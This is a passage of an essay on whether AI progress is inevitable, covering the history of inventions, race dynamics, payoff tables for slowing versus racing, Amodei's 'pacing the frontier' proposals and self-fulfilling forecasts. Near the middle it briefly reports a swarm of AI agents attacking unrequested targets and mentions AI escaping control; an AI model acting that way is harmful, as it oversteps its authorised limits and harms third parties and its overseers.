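Barnett and colleagues can reply that circumstances explain the differences. Rubber trees grew in the Americas, and Mesoamerica had no oxen or horses to pull carts. Drago finds the lack of draught animals an unconvincing explanation, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas without harnessing them to carts. But llamas can pull only a light cart, and Inca roads climbed mountainsides by stairways, so the Incas may have had good reasons to do without wheels. Even so, explaining the differences by circumstances weakens the claim that inventions will arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose. If the order depends on animals, terrain and the cost of labour, it may also depend on laws and taxes, which change costs as well.

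The comparison between hemispheres is far too coarse to show that dates can't move by years or decades, which is the timescale that matters to people deciding about a technology today. Farming and writing look nearly simultaneous because a gap of 3,000 years is small beside the 300,000 years or so that modern humans have existed. Farming probably also had a common trigger, since it began in several regions after the last ice age ended and the climate became warmer and steadier.

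### Inventions that came late

Some simple and useful inventions appeared centuries after they became possible, which should not happen if somebody soon takes every possible step. Weavers had passed the shuttle through the loom by hand for thousands of years before John Kay, an Englishman, patented the flying shuttle in 1733. A weaver could now send the shuttle across by jerking a cord, which made the work much faster and let one person weave wide cloth that had needed two. The device was made largely of wood and cord. Weaving was also a major industry in which saving labour was clearly profitable, so a lack of demand is not a good explanation for the delay.

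The stethoscope may be another invention that could have come much earlier, since the first one needed only paper. Doctors had listened to patients' chests since antiquity, sometimes with an ear against the skin. In 1816 the French physician René Laennec rolled up some sheets of paper, put one end to a young woman's chest and heard her heart more clearly than before. A determinist can answer that chest sounds became much more useful once doctors in Paris had begun to compare symptoms with what they found at autopsies, and that modern medicine was therefore the missing prerequisite.

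This reply may well be right about the stethoscope, but in hindsight someone can usually think of a missing condition for any late invention. The claim that inventions follow quickly once conditions are right is therefore empty unless its defenders can list those conditions beforehand. Heilbroner gives a case in which the technical conditions were present. Manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts in France and later in England, but the system did not catch on in either country because neither the government nor the market had much interest in it. It succeeded in America, mainly because of government support and expensive labour.

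### How society shapes a technology

Historians and sociologists have studied such influences closely since the 1980s. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, examined the bicycle. In the 1870s athletic young men admired the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, because it was fast and daring. Many women and older men thought it dangerous. The two groups wanted different machines, and inventors tried many designs. Harry Lawson built a low bicycle with a chain drive in 1879, but by Pinch and Bijker's account the modern type took 19 years to become standard. John Dunlop's air-filled tyre of 1888 reduced vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem. They accepted the tyre after riders using it began to win races.

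The history of the bicycle can support either side. Customers and racing clubs affected how long the design took to change. But designers everywhere ended up with two equal wheels, a chain and air-filled tyres, possibly because that arrangement is faster and safer than its rivals. Pinch and Bijker's evidence for social influence is stronger for the bicycle's form in the 1880s and the timing of its spread than for its final design.

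David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes two ways of automating machine tools after the Second World War. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand, and the machine recorded the movements and repeated them. With numerical control, engineers in an office wrote the instructions. The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control, and Noble argued that managers preferred it because it took power away from machinists. Numerical control could also cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could easily have made by hand, so power was not the only reason it succeeded. Even so, both methods were technically possible, and military money brought numerical control forward while record-playback languished.

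The historian Thomas Hughes took a middle position. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of electricity supply, he argued that a growing technological system acquires momentum as companies build plants, engineers train for particular jobs and governments write rules to suit it. People can direct a young system fairly easily, but an old one has so much money and so many careers invested in it that it shapes society more than society shapes it. One of Hughes's examples was the German chemical industry, which learned to make ammonia at high pressure before and during the First World War and afterwards used the same skills and equipment to make methanol and then petrol from coal. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reprinted Heilbroner's article together with an essay in which Hughes set out his theory of momentum.

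Momentum implies that control over pace declines with time, not that it disappears. Momentum also explains why technological change can look autonomous to people who encounter it late. But as the British writer David Collingridge pointed out in 1980, when a technology is young enough to change easily, people seldom know enough about its effects to decide how to change it.

Heilbroner's conclusion was closer to Hughes's than to Mechanize's. He thought technology seems to drive history mainly in societies where markets have freed technical change and public control over it is still rudimentary. He expected the problem of determinism to remain until people built stronger controls.

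### Drago's reply

Drago calls the Mechanize position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, and that many clever people who look at the same new technology will have similar ideas. But *Technocalvinism* argues that people at a given level of development can still choose what to work on next, so two groups may reach the same invention at the same time because both chose to look for it.

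Drago also points to lost knowledge. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared astronomical calculator, in the second century BC, and nobody made anything similarly complex until at least the 14th century. Roman methods of making durable concrete also disappeared for many centuries. Technological change therefore differs from a stream flowing into a valley, because a society can lose technologies if it stops training people to make them.

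Drago disputes the comparison with evolution, observing that humans have two eyes while spiders usually have eight. In an essay in Palladium Magazine, Zimmerman (2026) adds the biologist Jerry Coyne's objection that evolution depends on chance and circumstance. Vertebrates and octopuses did evolve similar eyes separately, as Barnett and colleagues say. Such cases show that different lineages can evolve the same good solution, but not how soon they will, and many lineages never do.

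Drago's strongest point is that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim. They begin with technology in general, but when they discuss bans they restrict the claim to technologies that offer large advantages and have no good substitutes. The narrower claim is more plausible and fits the evidence that more people work on important problems, but in making it they concede that much of the tech tree is optional.

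Drago overstates how much individual choices sped up AI. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI later released ChatGPT although many of its staff doubted it would succeed. Drago believes choices like these brought general AI decades closer. Forecasters did move their predicted dates much earlier, but that doesn't show how long the same steps would have taken otherwise. By the 2010s many well-funded laboratories were working on language models, and the evidence from inventions made independently by several people suggests that in such a crowded field another team would probably have found something similar within years. The choices may have sped up AI considerably, but not by decades.

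Barnett and colleagues are right that inventions arrive in a fixed order when each is a prerequisite for the next, but wrong to extend the claim to everything else. Their evidence supports a limit on how much one inventor or laboratory can affect the pace of a busy field, but gives little support for a limit on the field as a whole, as their own example from AI shows. From NVIDIA's revenue, they infer that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But the computing power was available by 2020 because companies had spent years buying and improving chips. Had they spent less, both the computing power and GPT-4 would have come later. The two-year gap between the chips and the model is short compared with the 34 years that biologists went without Mendel's laws, but it is about as much extra time as Amodei hopes slower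 progress could give to safety research.

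## Rivalry and the argument that someone else will do it

If another laboratory would soon have trained a model like GPT-4, OpenAI could have delayed it only briefly by holding back. Many people who build AI or advise governments on it apply this reasoning to every participant, including whole countries, and conclude that nobody can slow the field. "Accelerationist realism" describes this family of positions. It isn't the name of a movement, and not everyone it describes would accept the label. They disagree about whether faster AI is good, but they share three premises:

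1. The technology gives whoever has it a large economic or military advantage.
2. Several rivals are able to build it.
3. Nobody can bind all of them to a law or an agreement.

They conclude that if one actor holds back, this changes who leads but not when the technology arrives.

The conclusion depends on a further premise, that the rivals are close behind and won't slow down when the leader does. If the nearest rival were five years behind, a leader who stopped could delay the technology by up to five years. Even if the third premise is true today, it may become false later, since people can create new institutions.

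### Three versions

In the simplest version of this argument, Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence". They grant that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but think this was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They think AI, like nuclear weapons, is hard to give up, and that any country that declines to adopt it will quickly fall far behind.

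That last point is about using AI, which is different from developing it. Most countries use AI that somebody else developed. A country that stopped advancing the frontier would lose its lead, but it could still buy or copy what others made.

In January 2026 Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that the technology probably became inevitable when people invented the transistor. If one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

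Unlike Barnett and colleagues, Amodei fears much of what AI could do, and he thinks people can influence how it turns out. He also thought democracies could gain a little time by denying autocracies the chips and chipmaking equipment they need, which would set the autocracies back by a few years. The democracies could then use part of their lead to build AI more carefully, with common rules to restrain the race among their own companies. This plan assumes that one country can slow another's progress, so Amodei's claim was only that nobody could slow everyone at once.

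Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to choose which technologies to accelerate. He calls his position d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. *d/acc* (2025) argues that developers should speed up technologies that protect people without handing more power to a central authority, such as air filters, early detection of new viruses in wastewater, and vaccines with open-source instructions. Buterin opposes a general slowdown because delay does harm and because rivalry makes not advancing "unstable", since whoever finds deniable ways to cheat will get ahead. He thinks restraint has worked for a while in some fields, including nuclear weapons, but cannot work forever.

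Buterin's proposal is mainly about the order in which technologies arrive. People who work on AI safety raised the objection he found most compelling, which was that superintelligence might be only a few years away, so the defences would not be ready in time. He replied that he would first make people legally liable for harm done with AI. If convinced that this was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

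Buterin suggests building industrial AI chips that run only if three international bodies sign a permit every week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so a pause would not favour one participant over another. This directly answers the third premise, though it would not cover older chips or any that a government made in secret. His position also shows that someone can think restraint must eventually fail and still consider a two-year pause possible and valuable.

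### Selection among societies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe's 2015 article *On Technological Determinism* gives a more general account of how rivalry overrides people's wishes, through a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. Some combinations of technologies and institutions produce more wealth or military strength than others. Societies that lack these combinations lose wars, territory or trade unless they copy the societies that have them. Eventually most surviving societies use the powerful technologies, even if nobody planned this and many people would have preferred something else.

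According to Dafoe, the claim fits whole societies over long periods better than single decisions, and it depends on competition severe enough to harm those who fall behind. Japan's civil wars ended in the early 17th century, and its rulers then shut out most foreigners. For two centuries its gunsmiths fell further behind Europe's, with little harm to the country. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a generation.

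How long a society can hold out also depends on how much it loses by doing so. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent, the slower one is still about 60 percent as large as the faster one after 50 years. Amodei considers a future in which economies with advanced AI grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. An economy growing at 2 percent would be less than half as large after ten years as one that started at the same size and grew at 10 percent. If AI has effects on this scale, societies that abstain will suffer from competition much sooner than Japan did.

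But selection depends on differences between societies. If all the rivals slowed down equally, competition would not penalize any of them. Dafoe's mechanism explains why one society can seldom hold back alone for long. Whether several can hold back together depends on what each would gain by speeding up while the others did not.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose that two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are:

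| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains a point by racing, whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 1. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. A promise to slow doesn't help by itself, because each side gains by breaking it.

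The stag hunt is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who must work together to catch a deer, though each could catch a hare alone.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each side now prefers slowing together to racing alone. A's best choice depends on the probability p that B will slow:

- Slowing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p.
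- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Slowing and racing are equally good for A when p is 50 percent, and slowing is better when p is higher. With these preferences, two countries can therefore keep to a slowdown without anyone forcing them if they trust each other, but they will race if they don't.

The worse it is to be left behind, the more likely B must be to slow before A should slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. If slowing alone is worth −3 instead of 1, A should slow only if B is at least 83 percent likely to do so.

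Adding participants also makes trust harder. Suppose six companies are in the race and a slowdown fails if any one of them keeps racing. For a company to believe there is a 50 percent chance that all five others will slow down, it must think each is about 87 percent likely to do so, assuming they decide independently.

Which table is more accurate depends mostly on what happens to a country that races alone and wins. If it gains lasting power over its rivals, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. But if its AI might escape human control, the winner also endangers itself, and the situation is more like a stag hunt. Neither table describes Barnett and colleagues, who want faster automation for its own sake and would presumably race even if everyone else offered to stop.

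Some developers' statements about themselves fit the stag hunt. In a statement quoted in Lawfare, Anthropic says it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until developers share safety standards.

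Such statements are weak evidence of what a company would do. In both tables A does better when B slows, so even a company that intends to race has a reason to encourage its rivals to slow. Actions that require a company to give something up are stronger evidence. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of concerns about cybersecurity.

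### Amodei's change of position

During 2026, Amodei moved towards seeing the rivalry as a stag hunt. In June he called for mandatory tests of the most powerful models and for government power to block unsafe ones. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

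He also thought extra time had become more useful, because researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models about controlling dangerous ones. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he said, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

Amodei's two reasons lower the value of racing, even for the winner, and better research raises the value of slowing. In the terms of the tables, he mainly changed the payoffs, which doesn't mean he had come to trust his rivals more. In January he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so the extra year or two he hoped for in September could double the wait.

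Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the September essay, but a call to slow down from the leading company can look like an attempt to keep its lead. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by Berkowitz, said that Amodei's proposals would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is right about the dangers of a commercial race but doubts that the industry should police itself. In a stag hunt, this kind of suspicion makes each side less willing to rely on the other.

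In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a legal speed limit instead. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would delay AI. The estimates are medians from a model, and Lifland stresses that some are highly uncertain.

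| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying one model's initial training by six weeks while other research continued would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

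Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. It compares Anthropic to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The plan can make sense in a stag hunt, where making a sacrifice first may persuade the other side that cooperation is likely, but in a prisoner's dilemma a rival that can cheat undetected would take advantage of the pause.

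### How much rivals make up

Rivals may do only part of the work that one actor gives up, so replaceability is a matter of degree. Suppose that a company does 20 percent of the research in its field, and that at the present level of effort the field will reach some goal in ten years. The effect of the company's withdrawal depends on how its rivals respond:

| Rivals' response | Research effort left | Years until the goal |
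|---|---|---|
| They make up all the lost work | 100% | 10 |
| They make up 80% of it | 96% | 10.4 |
| They carry on as before | 80% | 12.5 |
| They cut back too, by half as much as the company did | 70% | 14.3 |

Accelerationist realists usually have the first row in mind. The last row is possible because competitors respond to one another. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to pursue it as well. Amodei partly agrees, writing in November that being ahead "accelerates the field". If a company speeds up its rivals by racing, holding back may relieve some of the pressure on them. But rivals could also see a chance to take the lead and spend more.

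What the company does with its resources matters too. If it closes, competitors can hire its researchers and rent its chips. If it keeps both and uses them for safety research, competitors have to find other people and chips. Both are scarce in AI, so competitors are unlikely to replace them fully in the short run.

How easily a company can be replaced also depends on its place in the supply chain. Several companies can train advanced models, but only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. If ASML stops selling to a country, no other supplier can quickly take its place. Amodei could therefore doubt that one AI company's restraint would matter and, without contradicting himself, expect controls on chipmaking equipment to delay a rival country by years.

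### Technologies that are not races

The first premise is also open to challenge. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander observes that nobody won lasting dominance by being first with electricity, cars or computers. The pioneers got rich, but now every developed country has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI and can catch up by copying.

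Alexander makes an exception for AI that improves itself extremely fast, because a country six months ahead might then gain centuries' worth of technology almost immediately. But the AI's developers would probably lose control of it, since they would have no time to correct its faults between versions. He accuses some people of inconsistency because they dismiss the dangers by calling AI an ordinary technology, but also reject any delay on the grounds that their country must win the race, which would matter only if AI were more than an ordinary technology.

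Alexander's ordinary examples understate how much a long lead can matter. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, British steam-powered gunboats easily defeated China's sailing junks, although steam power is not an all-or-nothing technology. But Britain was decades ahead in steam, so its victory doesn't show that a lead of a few months would be decisive. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would give a country military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances would still matter.

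Alexander's exception deserves more weight now than when he wrote. He doubted that AI would improve itself so quickly, because computing power often limited progress. AI has since begun to accelerate AI research, although Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that this acceleration was not yet self-sustaining. If it becomes self-sustaining, a short lead could grow into a long one, which would increase both the temptation to race and the danger to whoever won.

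### Changing the game

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, verification can make slowing worthwhile. Suppose both sides agree to slow, and each will start racing again if it catches the other cheating. A side that cheats without being caught gets 4. One that is caught gets 2, because both sides then race. If the chance of being caught is d, cheating is worth 4 − 2d on average. Keeping to the agreement is worth 3, so it is the better choice if d is above 50 percent. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, d would have to be above 87.5 percent.

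This assumes that the honest side discovers the cheating early enough to catch up. The faster AI improves, the less time inspectors have.

In a passage that Sloan quotes, Anthropic has said it will help build systems that let developers check whether others have really stopped. Amodei's September plan starts with outside evaluators working inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. He calls this the key step in verifying any slowdown, and Anthropic adopted it without waiting for its competitors. Such access is easier to arrange among companies in one country than with a foreign government that may want to hide what it is doing.

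Domestic law can also change the payoffs. If a government fined each racer more than one point in the first table, slowing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Karpf likewise writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulations reward some uses of technology and punish others. But the article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust rules discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, especially on a joint pause. Governments could remove that uncertainty. Between countries, nobody has the authority to collect a fine, so the third premise is much stronger there.

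The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Mechanize's determinism leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Kulveit thinks this has been happening, and that a civilization able to act deliberately could choose its own path of technological development. Reaching that point could take a century or more, which is too long if advanced AI is only years away. But a slowdown doesn't require all of humanity to act together, and governments can set up individual institutions much faster. In 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't bind either country, but it lets each ask about a suspicious event before assuming that the other has begun to race.

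## Predictions of inevitability that help to fulfil themselves

A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, and by racing it confirms what the rival feared. Expectations about a technology can work the same way. If people believe it will arrive soon, investors fund it, engineers move into the field, and officials plan for it instead of asking whether to allow it, all of which helps it arrive sooner. In 1948 Merton, the sociologist who studied simultaneous discoveries, called such beliefs self-fulfilling prophecies. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

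Scholars call the study of this process in technology the sociology of expectations. As *The Compulsory Imaginary* summarizes their work, promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise easier to keep. Spending can then create pressure for more spending. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of AI policy in China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable. The study also described a "lock-in" effect, in which governments need returns on their investments and need to keep the promises they have made.

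Resignation can also help a prediction come true, even when no money is involved. In *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), the political theorist Langdon Winner warns that people who ought to help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology will not bother to fight what they think is inevitable. "If everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, they probably will become so," he writes. He doesn't try to measure this effect. A frightening forecast may also have the opposite effect, by leading people to prevent what it predicts.

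### Hyperstition

Land uses the word "hyperstition" for an idea that helps to bring about what it describes, unlike a superstition, which he says is merely a false belief. In *Hyperstition* (Carstens, 2009), he calls a hyperstition "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". One of his examples is cyberspace, a word the novelist William Gibson coined in 1982. Land thinks the fictional idea helped to attract the investment that made it real.

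The example is only partly convincing. American researchers began connecting distant computers in 1969, before Gibson coined the word "cyberspace". His fiction may have made investors more eager in the 1990s, but cheap personal computers and the web gave them something to invest in. Land himself says that hyperstition works only in "favorable" circumstances, and that these need further investigation.

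In a simple model, investors pay for 10 units of research a year if they expect a technology within 15 years, and for 4 units if they don't.

| Research the technology needs | Arrival if investors expect it within 15 years | Arrival if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 4 years | 10 years |
| 100 units | 10 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 units | 100 years | 250 years |

When the technology needs 100 units, investors' forecasts come true whether they are optimistic or pessimistic. The same is true of any requirement from just over 60 units up to 150. A technology that needs less will arrive within 15 years even if investors doubt it, and one that needs more will take longer even if they believe in it. But in every row, the technology arrives sooner if investors believe in it and keep paying, so even a wrong forecast can speed it up.

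Land also describes hyperstitions as hints planted by the future. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used a similar image at one of the Senate hearings that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines. He put the value of AI with human-level general abilities at $14 quadrillion or more, and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". But investors are responding to estimates that people make today, which can be wrong.

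### Moore's law as a forecast and a schedule

*Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American, shows how casually Moore made his famous forecast. In 1965 Moore, who later co-founded Intel, ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild and was writing a magazine article to argue that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. Most of these circuits had so far gone into expensive equipment such as Minuteman missiles. He plotted the number of components on a chip, saw that it was doubling every year, and extended the line for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000. He said the forecast's precision had not mattered to his argument.

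The chip industry followed Moore's law more closely than Moore had imagined, and by 1997 he thought it had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to keep pace with it to remain competitive, so they did the necessary work. Moore put the whole industry's research spending at $20 to $30 billion a year. He believed the law had also helped Intel's Japanese competitors. The industry had seemed to move more or less at random, but once managers in Japan saw that memory chips quadrupled in capacity with each generation, they knew what to aim for.

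Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed his law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, so it couldn't keep to the law alone. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up roadmaps that fixed the direction and timing of innovation. This fits Moore's own account fairly well, since even the casual forecast of 1965 was part of a sales pitch.

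The first industry roadmap appeared in 1992 and the second in 1994. Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, explains that the process gave companies common performance targets and milestones and a shared path for research. Shared plans matter because a new generation of chips needs lenses, light-sensitive coatings, test equipment and much else, and production has to wait for whichever comes last.

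Suppose that a new generation of chips depends on ten suppliers, who work independently with no common target date, and each is equally likely to take two, three or four years. The chance that all ten finish within three years is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 percent, so the chips will nearly always take four years. If a roadmap persuades every supplier to aim for three years, and all succeed, the chips arrive a year earlier, even though suppliers still take three years on average.

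Progress sped up after the roadmaps began. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), each generation of chip technology had lasted three years since the 1960s. The industry disliked skipping a generation to reach one-gigabit memory, and got there by shortening the generations instead. Moore thought each company tried to get ahead of the published curve, which may help to explain the faster pace. But demand for personal computers was also booming in the 1990s, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the roadmaps contributed.

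People worked to keep up with Moore's law, but they also partly revised it to fit the progress they made. Mollick (2006) notes that Moore first gave a doubling time of one year and later two, while many publications gave 18 months. The economist Kenneth Flamm links the 18 months to memory chips, which quadrupled in capacity every three years. Over a decade, doubling every year gives about 1,000-fold growth, doubling every 18 months about 100-fold, and doubling every two years about 32-fold.

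Walden Rhines, a former chip-industry executive, denies that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes his argument that it is one case of the learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The cost of an electronic switch followed this pattern from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, which is good evidence that the trend did not begin with Moore's forecast. But a learning curve relates cost to cumulative production, not to time. If cost falls by 30 percent with each doubling, halving it takes about two doublings, which is two years if cumulative production doubles every year and six years if it doubles every three.

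Moore's law was both a trend and a plan. Moore noticed the trend before anyone had planned it, and the physics of silicon allowed engineers to keep shrinking components for decades. Companies then turned the trend into a schedule and spent heavily to keep to it. Without the schedule, chips would probably still have improved, but less regularly and perhaps more slowly. Even with a schedule, companies could fall behind. Intel expected to produce chips with its 10-nanometre process by about 2016, but manufacturing problems delayed volume sales until 2019.

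### How people talk about AI as inevitable

In a later essay in *Understanding Moore's Law*, Moore observed that people had come to connect the term "Moore's Law" with nearly any exponential change in technology. Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" is an example. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) places Altman among the "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and compares their writings with those of sceptics. It traces the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological growth will stay exponential.

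Fisher and Severini give examples of poor long-range predictions on both sides. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had earlier extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, who thinks growth usually levels off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72 percent, but it is now above 90 percent in the United States.

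AI has improved very quickly since Fisher and Severini wrote, which counts in favour of the transformationalists. But Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A correct forecast can't settle whether they are right, because the forecaster may have foreseen the outcome or helped to cause it.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* looks at how such beliefs enter politics. Its author, Rachel Leach, studied six Senate hearings, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and sorted passages of one to six lines into themes. The dominant themes were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it. Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators took them up. The order of events does not always fit this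 account, since Senator Cory Booker used the image of the genie and the bottle at the first hearing, two hearings before Dally of NVIDIA did.

Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee that held the hearings, predicted that a pause would not happen. A pause becomes less likely when someone with the power to propose one says there won't be one. He also compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers, a problem that Congress can address. The study doesn't show that talk of inevitability changed any senator's position, and some senators may have opposed a pause for other reasons, such as fear of China.

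Oldenburg and Papyshev examined one text from each of three camps, represented by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Andreessen's manifesto. They compared the texts' visions of the future, social values, views of science and beliefs about human agency, and judged all three to be deterministic. MIRI, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, expects catastrophe unless governments create an "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen sees free markets as the only way to prosperity. DAIR, which concentrates on the harm that AI does to marginalized communities, expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist.

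This uses the word "deterministic" loosely. A forecast with an "unless" implies that people's choices matter, and MIRI publishes its warning in the hope that the catastrophe won't happen. One text per camp is also little evidence, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* is a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". It finds that both men present themselves as sober judges and then make sweeping predictions. Each treats advanced AI as the next stage of history, mentions risks without letting them alter the forecast, and describes a future that seems to require companies like his own. Altman reduces decades of research and investment to the words "deep learning worked". Yet he also writes that reaching the new age depends on "compute,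 energy, and human will", and people decide how much of each to supply. Because the study does not examine the essays' readers, it is evidence that the two men tried to shape expectations, but not that they succeeded.

### Why campaign for something inevitable?

Leach notices a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as inevitable, but also as so fragile that anything more than light regulation would hold it back. Mechanize raises the same puzzle, because it is looking for engineers to help with automation it considers inevitable.

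Critics of Marxism made an older version of this objection when they joked that nobody would found a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied in 1898 that human effort is among the causes of social change but not of an eclipse. The reply is a good one, but it means that Marxists can't claim a fixed date for the change, because an event that depends on effort may come earlier or later according to how much effort people make.

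Mechanize's founders want the benefits of automation sooner. Other people care about what else will be happening when powerful AI arrives. Someone who wants it to arrive while democracies still lead in making chips has a reason to hurry, and someone who wants safety research to be ready first has a reason to delay. All of them assume that the date can change.

Competition over who owns a technology can also change when it arrives. Dally spoke to senators about preserving the American lead, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that strengthens democracy, unlike AI built to serve the Chinese Communist Party. In principle, a different owner could get the technology without changing the date it arrives. But a company that wants to be first usually has to finish before its rival would have. If the rival would finish in year 10 and the newcomer finishes in year 9, the world gets the technology a year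 sooner. The newcomer might instead win by hiring away the rival's engineers. The world might then get the technology on the same date, but only because the newcomer had delayed the rival.

Some claims that a technology is inevitable are sales pitches. *Taking apart the roads ahead*, which discusses Bill Gates's book *The Road Ahead*, argues that computer companies describe a single path into the future, open only to people who buy the latest products, and hope that customers will make the prediction come true. Calling a technology inevitable may also discourage its opponents, but this helps its promoters only if those opponents could otherwise have slowed it down.

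### Forecasts that money did not fulfil

In 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, after the metaverse, a shared virtual world that the novelist Neal Stephenson had imagined in 1992. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped that the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. The idea could be called a hyperstition as fairly as cyberspace could, and one of the world's richest companies was funding it. Meta's virtual- and augmented-reality division lost more than $70 billion from 2021 to 2025 without persuading many people to visit its virtual worlds regularly. Brown and Duguid argue in *Don't Count Society Out* that technological prophets tend to overlook the society in which people will use a technology.

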